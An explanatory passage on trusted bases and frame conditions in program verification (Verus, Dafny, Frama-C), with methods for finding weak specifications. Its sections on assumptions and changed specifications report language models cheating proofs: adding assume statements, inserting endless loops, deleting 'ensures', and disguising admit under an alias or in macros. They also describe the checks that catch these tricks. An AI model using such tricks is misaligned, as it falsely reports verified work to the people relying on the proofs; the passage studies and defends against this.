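Copying the specification from the code is probably an even greater danger for frames than for results. When a program computes the wrong value, its code contradicts the requirement, and a careful model can detect that. But a requirement such as "return the largest element" doesn't mention keeping the array unchanged, so a function that also erases the array doesn't contradict it. A model writing the frame may then have only the code to go by. Adding "without changing the array" to the English requirement would at least give the model something to compare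 the code with.

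## What must be trusted besides the specification?

Even a proof against a perfect specification depends on a trusted base, which is everything that verification relies on but does not check. For example, the contract for the earlier function that returns the largest element of an array could require it to return the largest of the original elements and allow no writes. A version that sets the array to zeros should then fail verification, but a flaw in any part of the trusted base could let it pass.

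| What the proof relies on | How the erasing function could still pass |
|---|---|
| Assumptions in the proof | The body begins by assuming "false" |
| Functions exempt from checking | A marker tells the verifier to believe the contract without reading the body |
| Library contracts | The body calls a library function that clears the array, but whose contract promises no writes |
| A precondition that some call can meet | The contract requires n to be both positive and negative |
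| The verifier and its solver | The solver crashes and the tool reports success |
| The compiler | The source code only reads the array, but the compiled code writes to it |

### Assumptions and unchecked functions

In Verus, `assume(P)` adds P to the known facts without proof, and `admit()` accepts the current goal without proof. The marker `external_body` makes Verus accept a function's contract without checking its body. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros et al., 2026) explains that these features exist for facts about hardware, libraries and the environment, which lie outside the verified code. A model can also use them to skip the hard part of a proof, and Verus will still report zero errors.

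The strongest assumption is `assume(false)`. A proof obligation has the form P ⇒ W, and the assumption becomes part of P. This makes P false, so the implication is true whatever W is, and the verifier counts everything after the statement as proved.

A narrower assumption may well be true, but Verus still doesn't check it. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to write Verus proofs. One example is a function that checks whether every number in an array is below a threshold. It loops through the array, returns false at the first number that isn't, and returns true if it finds none. The code is correct, but the proof needs a loop invariant stating that the numbers already checked are below the threshold. Instead, the model added an assumption after the loop that all the numbers were below the threshold.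 Verus would have accepted the same assumption even if the loop had skipped the last number.

A model can get the effect of `assume(false)` without using that statement. In another of Di and colleagues' examples, a model inserted an endless loop just before a function's return value. The program never reaches the return, so under partial correctness the postcondition holds trivially. Verus has since closed this gap by requiring every loop to have a measure that decreases on each pass.

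Assumptions are acceptable if people can see and judge them. Antoneac and colleagues' doubly linked lists depended on up to 46 assumptions. The team also grades each result by which parts are proved and which are trusted, on a scale from fully proved code to lists in which most or all of the operations that change the list are trusted.

### Contradictory preconditions

Suppose someone adapts `parse_value`, the function that adds two numbers from a buffer, so that it stores the sum in the same buffer. The new contract requires `eaten == &buf[1]` but still requires `eaten` to be separate from the buffer. No call can satisfy both preconditions, so any function body meets the contract, including one that fills the buffer with zeros.

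A verified caller would have to prove the precondition, so trying to verify a call exposes the mistake. If all the callers are unverified C code, the mistake goes undetected.

One way to detect a contradiction in the contract or the axioms is to have the verifier try to prove "false" at the start of the body. A successful proof means there is a contradiction, but a failed one doesn't rule it out, because the solver may have missed it. Verifying a sample call with concrete arguments is more conclusive, because it shows that at least one call can meet the precondition.

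A contradictory axiom is worse than a contradictory precondition because callers don't have to establish the axiom. In one of Strelbytska and colleagues' examples, a lemma marked `external_body` ensures `false`, so any proof that uses the lemma succeeds.

Their experiment also gives a rough idea of how often empty theorems arise by accident. They translated descriptions of distributed systems from TLA+, a specification language, into Verus, and set aside every theorem that Verus could prove with an empty proof. These made up 145 of 6,070 translations by a conventional program (2.4%) and 1,235 of 13,608 translations by language-model agents (9.1%). Some of these theorems were probably easy to prove, so the share with contradictory assumptions must be lower.

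### Changed specifications

Di and colleagues report that models cheated most often by changing the specification. In one case, the model had to prove that the set of natural numbers below n is finite and has n elements. It deleted the keyword `ensures`, which turned both claims into preconditions, so the lemma assumed what it was supposed to prove.

Di and colleagues saw cheating especially in smaller models. They warn that training without a filter makes it worse, because successful tricks become training examples. They don't report how often it happened. Models also alter a program's logic to make it verify, according to *DafnyPro* (2026), which uses Dafny's parser to reject such edits. In the VeriFast experiment described earlier, 9% of the outputs contained changed code.

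Di and colleagues use two automatic checks:

- Compare the specification before and after. A parser turns each function's specification into a syntax tree, and the check computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from the leaves upward. If a function is missing or its fingerprint has changed, the check rejects the proof. Extra spaces make no difference, but even a harmless change from `a < b` to `b > a` leads to rejection.
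- Look for new assumptions. The check finds every `assume`, `admit`, `external_body` and similar marker in the original program and in the model's version, and rejects the proof if the model has added any.

The second check must catch disguised markers. Strelbytska and colleagues list one proof that imports `admit` under the name `shh` and another that hides `assume(false)` in a macro. Their check therefore rejects any new marker in the file outside comments.

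Giving the model no access to the specification is safer still. In part of Strelbytska and colleagues' experiments, the model returned only the body of the proof, and a script inserted it into the original file. Where agents worked on the files directly, the checks that determined whether to accept the result ran under a separate user account. Bursuc and colleagues also had models fill in marked gaps, and they anticipated that a model could open a comment in one gap and close it in a later one, commenting out the specification between them. They found no model that did this.

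For code that changes the heap, the comparison must cover Dafny's `modifies` clauses, Rust's parameter types, and helper definitions, as well as preconditions and postconditions. In Rust, changing a parameter from `&Vec` to `&mut Vec` gives a function permission to write to the vector. If a contract allows writes to `nodes(l)`, a model could redefine `nodes` as the set of all objects without changing the contract's text. The comparison tool that Strelbytska and colleagues build on covers function signatures and the bodies of specification functions, so it should catch both changes.

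These checks protect a specification whether it is good or bad. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found no cheating that their scripts had missed, but roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original. If the model writes the specification itself, there is no earlier version to compare it with, so only the search for assumptions still works.

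### Library contracts and undeclared writes

Programs call libraries and the operating system, whose code the verifier usually doesn't see. Someone therefore writes a contract for each such function, and the verifier trusts it. Suppose a C library comes with this contract:

```
requires \valid(buf + (0..n-1));
assigns  \nothing;
int checksum(char *buf, int n);
```

The real function sets the last byte to 0 before it computes the checksum. A caller stores 3, 5, 8 in a buffer, calls `checksum`, and asserts that the last byte is still 8. Frama-C proves the assertion because the contract rules out any change, but the byte is 0 when the program runs.

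If `checksum` were part of the verified program, its proof would fail at the undeclared write. Here nobody checks the body, so every caller's proof succeeds with a false fact, and the callers of those callers may rely on it too. A wrong postcondition in a library contract is also dangerous, but it affects only callers that use that claim, whereas a wrong frame can falsify any fact in a caller's proof about the memory that the function changes without declaring it.

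The same happens in separation logic if a trusted function writes to memory that its precondition doesn't mention. The frame rule preserves the caller's assertions about that memory across the call, although they may no longer be true.

The opposite of the earlier advice about missing write sets applies to trusted methods without a body. Dafny's default, an empty set, is safer for a method with a body, but for a trusted method without one it becomes an unchecked assumption that nothing changes. ACSL's default is safer there, because a function with neither a body nor an `assigns` clause may modify everything.

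Rust gives partial protection. The compiler still applies its reference rules to a function marked `external_body`, so safe code can't write through an ordinary shared reference. But if the function receives `&mut Account` and its contract incorrectly specifies that the branch stays the same, neither the compiler nor Verus will detect the error.

### Faults in three verified systems

An undeclared side effect of this kind caused one of the faults reported in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). The study examined three research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several servers: IronFleet, verified in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, both verified in Coq (now called Rocq).

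Chapar sent messages with a function from OCaml's standard library. If a message was too large for a network packet, the call failed, but the beginning of the message stayed in the library's internal buffer and could be added to the front of a later message. The combined packet could have the correct format, so other servers stored data that no client had sent. The function's documentation didn't mention this behaviour.

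Through code review and testing, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 faults in total.

| Where the faults lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer between the verified code and its environment | 11 | Verdi assumed that one system call would return a client's whole request, and crashed when it received only part |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the solver had crashed |
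| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The researchers searched specifically for protocol faults in the verified systems, in a process that took more than eight months, and found none. In four unverified systems, users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs within a year. The unverified systems are much larger and have many more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable. Still, the proofs seem to have prevented bugs in the parts they covered.

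The researchers confirmed the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program so that it no longer recognised repeated requests. Dafny still verified the changed program. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't require the program to recognise repeated requests.

One fault counted in the outer layer appeared in code generated from a verified function. The proof assumed unlimited memory, but when a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a recursive function on the leading server ran out of stack memory and crashed the leading server.

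Most of the faults were in a few hundred lines of interface code, so the researchers recommend testing that part intensively. Their toolkit duplicates network packets, interrupts disk writes and makes system calls fail. It also tests specifications and verification tools, and it detects 13 of the 16 faults.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the lack of protocol faults to redundancy. A wrong program passes only if an error in the specification or the verifier happens to hide the program's error. This is unlikely when people write the program. It may be more likely when a model keeps trying until the verifier accepts, because exploiting a gap in the trusted base is one way to succeed.

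### Bugs in verifiers and compilers

If the solver wrongly reports that no input makes an obligation false, the verifier accepts an incorrect program. The tool faults that Fonseca and colleagues found were simpler. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading Dafny's output after the message that there were no errors, so it missed the next message, which reported that the solver had crashed. The distribution contained incompatible libraries that caused this crash, so the tool could accept any program, even one that asserted "false".

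Fuzzing, which means running software on many random inputs, has exposed more bugs in verification tools. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) reports that early work with randomly generated C programs found fifty bugs in Frama-C, and that several groups have since fuzzed Dafny's verifier and compiler. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026) lists issues that a fuzzer found in another verifier, VerCors. A crash doesn't by itself make a verifier accept wrong code, but it can lead to that, as IronFleet's build tool shows.

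A compiler bug can make a program wrong even when its source code has been proved correct. If Dafny proves that `absolute(-3)` returns 3, but the compiler drops the minus sign from `y := -x`, the compiled program returns −3. Donaldson calls such bugs particularly insidious because neither code review nor verification of the source will find them, but he isn't fully convinced that bugs in verification tools cause much harm in practice. None of the studies of model-written proofs discussed above reports a model exploiting a solver bug. The tricks they describe use documented language features, except for the endless loop, which exploited a gap in Verus's rules.

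### What proof checkers and verified compilers remove

Dafny and Verus normally rely on the SMT solver's answer without checking a proof of it. In Rocq and Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of the finished proof, so nobody has to trust the model or the software that searched for it, as with SynVer's proofs about C programs. Rocq and Lean can also list the axioms that a theorem depends on, which is more reliable than searching the text for keywords.

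The kernel can't check whether the theorem is the right one. People still have to trust the specification, the formal definition of the programming language, any contracts for outside functions, and the kernel itself.

A verified compiler comes with a proof that the code it produces behaves like the source program. CompCert, a verified C compiler, has 42,000 lines of Coq. According to Donaldson, about 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define the languages it translates between, and 32,000 are the proof. The proof means readers don't need to trust the 6,000 lines of compiler, but they still need to trust the language definitions. Fonseca and colleagues cite a study that tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert, so the proof didn't cover everything that could go wrong.

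Another way to remove the compiler from the trusted base is to verify the compiled program directly, as Google DeepMind's agents did with Signal's encryption library. The proof then relies on a formal definition of the processor's instructions, and on the hardware following it.

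## How can a missing frame condition be found?

A missing frame condition doesn't cause an error message, so someone has to look for it. Researchers have built several tools that find gaps in specifications, though mostly gaps in what a function returns. The maximum function that erases its array shows whether these tools also work for side effects. Here is a Dafny contract for it that compares the result with the original elements:

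```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  modifies a
  ensures  forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> m >= old(a[i])
  ensures  exists i :: 0 <= i < a.Length && m == old(a[i])
```

For [3, 5] the result must be 5, but the array may end up with any contents. There are two things to find. If the code erases the array, someone needs to learn about the unwanted write. If the code is harmless, the contract is still too loose, which matters as soon as a person or a model replaces the code. (The outcomes for `Max` below follow from how each method works, not from published runs.)

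### Changing the code

Mutation testing makes a small change to a program and checks whether its tests fail. MutDafny, a tool by Amaral and colleagues, uses the verifier instead of tests. It changes the code in one place, leaves the contract unchanged and runs Dafny again. If Dafny rejects the changed program, called a mutant, the contract is strict enough to exclude that change. If the mutant still verifies, either the contract is too weak or the change made no difference to the program's behaviour.

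The researchers ran MutDafny on 794 programs. It generated 112,810 mutants, and 31,515 of them survived. That was too many to read, so the researchers picked 24 files at random. One person spent eight hours examining the 284 survivors in methods with postconditions. Of these, 77 pointed to five weak specifications, about one per 241 lines of code. Another 157 behaved the same as the original program, and the remaining 50 were inconclusive. All five weak specifications were too loose about results, for example by allowing a list to leave out elements. Language models had written four of the five programs.

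MutDafny's mutations replace, delete or swap pieces of existing code, and none of them adds a write to an argument. The harmless version of `Max` only reads the array, so none of its mutants would erase anything, and the unnecessary `modifies a` would go undetected. (If the code calls another method, MutDafny may replace the call with one to a method of the same signature, which could happen to write to the array.)

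MutDafny can do better if the unwanted write is already in the code. Suppose the code finds an array's maximum, sets every element to 0 and then returns the maximum. MutDafny can delete the assignment `a[i] := 0`, and the mutant still verifies because the contract doesn't mention the array's final contents. A reviewer of this mutant will see that the deleted line changes the caller's array for no stated purpose.

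Even this check would miss the flaw in Prevosto's original example. There, the contract compares the result with the final elements, and the code writes zeros and returns 0. Deleting the write breaks the proof, because if the elements are 3 and 5, 0 isn't the largest. Returning 1 instead of 0 also breaks it. Dafny would reject both mutants, so the contract would look strict even though the function overwrites its input.

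One way to adapt mutation to frames is to insert a write, such as `a[0] := a[0] + 1`, just before the function returns. For the harmless `Max`, this mutant verifies with `modifies a` and fails without it. The write always changes the caller's array, so the mutant can't be equivalent to the original program, and reviewers wouldn't waste time checking whether it is.

Another way is to change the contract instead of the code. Amaral and colleagues describe an earlier tool, IronSpec, that makes a specification stricter and checks whether the method still verifies. It found two specification faults in 14 Dafny methods this way. For a frame, one could delete a single entry from the write set and run the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the function doesn't need that permission. If it fails, the function probably writes to that location, and a person can decide whether it should. This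 takes one verifier run per entry.

Language models can write more inventive mutants than a fixed list of changes can produce, if the set-up allows it. In *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (2026), a model looks for programs that satisfy a weakened Verus contract but violate the English requirement. The prompt allows only a pure expression without statements, so the model can't propose a program that writes to its arguments. *SWE-Proof* (2026) describes agents that write whole implementations to attack a specification. For one specification, they submitted twenty, and two wrong ones verified at first, which exposed gaps in the specification. A third also verified, but it passed the task's hidden tests and was a different correct solution. An agent with this much freedom could find the erasing version of `Max`, though it might not try it.

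### Checking what the proof used

Mutation needs many verifier runs, while proof coverage gets similar information from a single proof. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) describes how Amazon added proof coverage to Dafny and to Boogie, the intermediate language Dafny uses for verification.

After proving an obligation, an SMT solver can report which facts it used, a set called the unsatisfiable core. Tomb and Joshi attach a label to every assignment, call, assertion, precondition, postcondition and loop invariant. If a label is missing from the core, the proof didn't use that part of the program. An unused precondition is unnecessary, and an unused assignment is either unreachable or not constrained by the specification.

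One example is a binary search without a postcondition. Dafny only has to prove that the search never reads outside the array. This proof depends on how the function calculates the middle position but not on its return statements, so the function could return anything and still pass verification.

In the version of `Max` that finds the maximum before erasing the array, the assignment `a[i] := 0` doesn't help to prove that m is the largest original element, so Dafny should highlight it in the source as unused. An automatic pipeline that reads only Dafny's warnings would miss the write, because those warnings cover only redundant and contradictory specifications.

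Proof coverage misses the same two cases as MutDafny. In Prevosto's version, the proof depends on the unwanted write, so the write counts as used. In the harmless version, there is no write to highlight, and Tomb and Joshi don't label `modifies` clauses, so the unnecessary permission isn't reported.

On four Dafny code bases, including Amazon's encryption library, the analysis gave 707 warnings, about three quarters of them for redundant assumptions or assertions. It also exposed a contradiction in Dafny's background axioms about newly allocated objects, which affected one of the projects and has since been fixed. Total verification time rose by between 20% and 73%, mostly because of a few very hard proofs. Tomb and Joshi acknowledge that the method can miss gaps, partly because a solver may include facts in the core that the proof didn't need.

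### Proving that only one outcome is possible

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for programs whose code and contract come from a model. The test combines an ordinary proof that the code satisfies its contract with a reverse proof that the contract allows only what the code does.

One example of the reverse proof uses a function that should return the larger of a and b, but whose postcondition requires only that the result be at least a. The proof assumes that an arbitrary value satisfies the postcondition, then calls the function and checks whether the result must equal that value. If a is 1 and b is 2, the function returns 2, but the postcondition also allows 7, so the proof fails and reveals the gap in the postcondition.

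This comparison covers only the returned value. The contract for `Max` already fixes that value at 5 for the array [3, 5], so a reverse proof about results alone would succeed. Zeng and colleagues' tool handles some changed arrays, but Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) point out in *DafnyCert* that the tool leaves out changes to an object's own fields, such as an account's branch.

DafnyCert defines an outcome more broadly, as the returned value together with the final contents of everything the method may modify. If P is the precondition and Q(x, y) means that the contract allows outcome y for input x, the tool tries to prove

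for all x, y and y′: if P(x), Q(x, y) and Q(x, y′), then y = y′.

It does this by calling the method twice, on separate copies of the same input. For `Max`, the check looks roughly like this:

```
method Max_check(a1: array<int>, a2: array<int>)
    returns (m1: int, m2: int)
  requires a1 != a2 && a1.Length > 0
  requires a1[..] == a2[..]
  modifies a1, a2
  ensures  m1 == m2 && a1[..] == a2[..]
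{
  m1 := Max(a1);
  m2 := Max(a2);
}
```

Dafny uses only the contract of `Max` here, not its body. The contract implies that both results are 5, but it also allows one array to end as [3, 5] and the other as [0, 0]. Dafny therefore can't prove the last condition, whichever body `Max` has. If someone deletes `modifies a` from the contract, neither call can change its array and the condition holds. Unlike MutDafny and proof coverage, this check also exposes the gap in Prevosto's version, whose contract allows both a result of 5 with the final array [3, 5] and a result of 0 with the final array [0, 0].

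A failed reverse proof doesn't establish that the contract is weak, because the solver may need help to complete the proof. DafnyCert therefore looks for a concrete counterexample, using MutDafny's mutations and nine new ones. A counterexample consists of a mutant that still verifies and an input on which the mutant and the original program give different outcomes. For example, one contract for a function that counts missing ladder rungs required only a non-negative result. A mutant that always returned 0 therefore verified, although the original returned 462 for a single rung at height 463 and steps of at most 1. One of the new mutations sets the first or last element of a collection to a default value. This mutation could expose the gap in `Max` if the tool applies it to an argument and not just to a result.

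Silva and colleagues tested 3,910 verified Dafny methods from two benchmarks. DafnyCert settled 91.3% of them automatically, and the researchers settled the rest with further proofs and counterexamples. They found that 587 contracts allowed exactly one outcome and 3,323 allowed more than one. Successful reverse proofs took a median of 2.6 seconds, and successful counterexample searches took 35 seconds. ProofPulse, which rates contracts by proof coverage, classified 393 of the 3,323 weak contracts as strong.

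The study excluded self-referential reference types, which would include the usual linked-list nodes. Even defining "the same outcome" is harder for lists, because two correct calls may allocate new nodes at different addresses. A check would have to compare values and links instead of addresses.

A reverse proof can also fail because the contract deliberately allows more than one result. For example, a function that returns the elements common to two arrays might be allowed to return either [4, 5] or [5, 4]. Zeng and colleagues report a different kind of failure for a method that swaps an array's first and last elements, which they fixed by adding a postcondition that the array's length stays the same. Dafny arrays can't change length, so the contract didn't need this postcondition. The check probably lost this fact when it replaced the array with an arbitrary one. Silva and colleagues make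 two real calls partly to avoid losing facts this way.

A successful reverse proof shows only that the contract is precise, not that it matches the task. Suppose a model sees the erasing version of `Max` and adds the postcondition that every element is 0 afterward. The contract now allows only one outcome, so the reverse proof succeeds even though `Max` still erases the array. Zeng and colleagues show a similar case with a return value. The task was to count the ways to arrange n players in a tournament bracket, but the program calculated 2ⁿ⁻¹, the number of ways the matches could turn out. The contract required exactly that formula, so the code satisfied the contract without doing the task. To catch such errors, Zeng and colleagues translate the contract back into English for the user to check.

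### Testing the contract with good and bad outcomes

A contract can also be tested before any code exists. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) starts with an input and its correct output. A script replaces the function's body with one that produces this output, and Dafny checks whether the contract accepts it. The script then changes the output in up to five ways and checks whether the contract rejects each wrong version. The contract's score is the share of wrong outputs it rejects.

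The common elements of the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10] are 4 and 5. A contract written by GPT-4 for this task also accepted [4] alone and scored 0.6, although people had labelled it strong. Lahiri managed to check 64 of 153 contracts this way, and the scores mostly agreed with the human labels. At least three contracts labelled strong were too weak. The checks also revealed mistakes in the tests, one of which incorrectly gave the cube of 5 as 25.

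`Max` would get a perfect score. For [3, 5], its contract accepts 5 and rejects every other result. The test never sets the array's final contents, so it can't check whether the contract rejects an erased array.

To test for side effects, each outcome has to include the memory after the call as well as the result:

| Result | Array after the call | Correct? | With `modifies a` | Without `modifies a` |
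|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | [3, 5] | Yes | Accepted | Accepted |
| 4 | [3, 5] | No | Rejected | Rejected |
| 5 | [0, 5] | No | Accepted | Rejected |
| 5 | [3, 0] | No | Accepted | Rejected |

A script could generate the last two rows. It would record every location the function can reach through its arguments and global variables, then change one location at a time that should have kept its value. For `deposit`, this gives one bad outcome with the wrong branch and another with the wrong bank.

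For linked structures, the record should include addresses and freed nodes as well as values. A function that copies a list instead of reusing it produces the same values at different addresses, and a function that frees a node makes any other pointers to it invalid. Some tests also need overlapping arguments. For example, the error in `parse_value`, which adds two numbers from a buffer, appears only if the output address is inside the buffer.

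The expected outcome must come from someone who knows what the code is meant to do, or from code that people already trust. If a tester runs the version of `Max` that erases the array and records its result as the expected outcome, the expected array will be [0, 0], and a contract that protects the array will fail the test.

Later work generates wrong outputs that test specifications better, but it still focuses on outputs. In *VeriScale* (2026), a model writes programs that exploit weak specifications, and the method keeps any wrong outputs that the postconditions accept. *VeriContest* (2026) records inputs aimed at likely failures together with the outputs of a reference program. Agarwal and colleagues also test their specifications on pairs of inputs and outputs. None of these methods would detect an erased array unless its final contents counted as part of the output.

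### Forbidding writes by default

Avoiding an unnecessary permission is easier than finding it later. A project could start every function with an empty write set and pass arguments through read-only references or as immutable values. A model would have to request permission for its code to modify anything, and a person would approve or refuse before the proof begins. The approved list would become part of the locked specification, so the model couldn't extend it to make a proof succeed.

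For the functions discussed so far, the list could be very short:

| Function | Permitted changes to existing memory |
|---|---|
| `Max` | None |
| `deposit` | The account's balance |
| `append_tail` | The link at the end of the list |
| `parse_value` | `*eaten`, which must lie outside the buffer |

A person can see that a function that finds an array's maximum shouldn't change the array, without reading logical formulas. A program analysis could even use the code to draft a list of what the function may change, as long as a person compares that list with what the function is meant to change.

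Omitting a necessary permission makes the proof fail, which reveals the mistake. In a Java example from *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), a program that finds an array's minimum failed verification because the clause listing its loop's writes omitted some local variables. A clause that is too broad does not cause this kind of failure.

According to *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023), Dafny's `:autocontracts` attribute can also generate frame conditions for classes, although programmers may still need to write some conditions by hand for tree and hash sets. The generated frame lets a method change anything that belongs to its object. That protects other objects, but it wouldn't stop `deposit` from moving the account to another branch.

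Immutable values are the strictest option. If `Max` receives a Dafny sequence instead of an array, it can't change the caller's data under any contract. Code that needs to change data, such as a sorting function, then has to build and return a new sequence. Postconditions are still necessary for the locations that code is permitted to change, since `deposit` could otherwise set the balance to 0. No one seems to have measured how many frame errors these rules prevent in model-written code.

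### How well people spot errors

All these methods eventually rely on a person to say what the program should do. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can determine whether a specification is correct, and that tools should therefore make checking it easy, for example through tests and brief questions.

There is little evidence on how well people check specifications. The best comes from Dafny-Synthesis, a collection of small model-written programs whose contracts people had labelled as strong or weak. Silva and colleagues' counts imply that 185 of the contracts they tested had been labelled strong. Of these, 19 (about one in ten) allowed more than one outcome. Some of those 19 labels may still be right, because a task can have several acceptable answers.

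Zeng and colleagues judged 12 of 50 expert-written contracts from the same collection to be ambiguous, including the one for the swap method with the unchanged length. Lahiri's three mislabelled contracts come from this collection too, so the three studies aren't independent.

These results mostly concern returned values. *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?* (2025) included a user study with 31 practitioners, but it examined the difficulties of working with such languages, not how reliably people find mistakes. No one seems to have removed frame conditions from contracts and counted how many reviewers noticed.

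Reviewers would probably do better with concrete examples than with formulas. "This contract allows [3, 5] to become [0, 0]" is easier to judge than a `modifies` clause. DafnyCert's counterexamples already have this form, since each gives an input and two different outcomes.

### Costs and blind spots

| Method | Detects the write in an erasing `Max` | Detects the loose contract of a harmless `Max` | Main cost |
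|---|---|---|---|
| MutDafny | Yes, unless the proof depends on the write | No | 18 minutes of computing per program on average, plus human review |
| Proof coverage | Probably, with the same exception | No | 20–73% more verification time |
| Reverse proof, results only | No | No | Usually seconds per method |
| Reverse proof, final memory included | Yes | Yes | Usually seconds, plus help with harder proofs |
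| Contract tests, results only | No | No | Trusted expected results |
| Contract tests, final memory included | Yes | Yes | Trusted expected results and memory contents |
| No writes by default | Yes | Yes | A human decision for each requested write |

MutDafny, proof coverage and reverse proofs can run without a trusted statement of intent, but someone still has to interpret what they find. An unused write might be a mistake or might update a useful cache that the contract doesn't mention. Contract tests and lists of permitted changes need such a statement from the start.

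The methods also work well together. A project could start with empty write sets, then delete each permission the model requests and rerun the verifier to see whether the code needs it. A person would only have to review the permissions that remain. For the locations they cover, a reverse proof that includes the final memory can show whether the postcondition fixes the new values or still allows unexpected ones.
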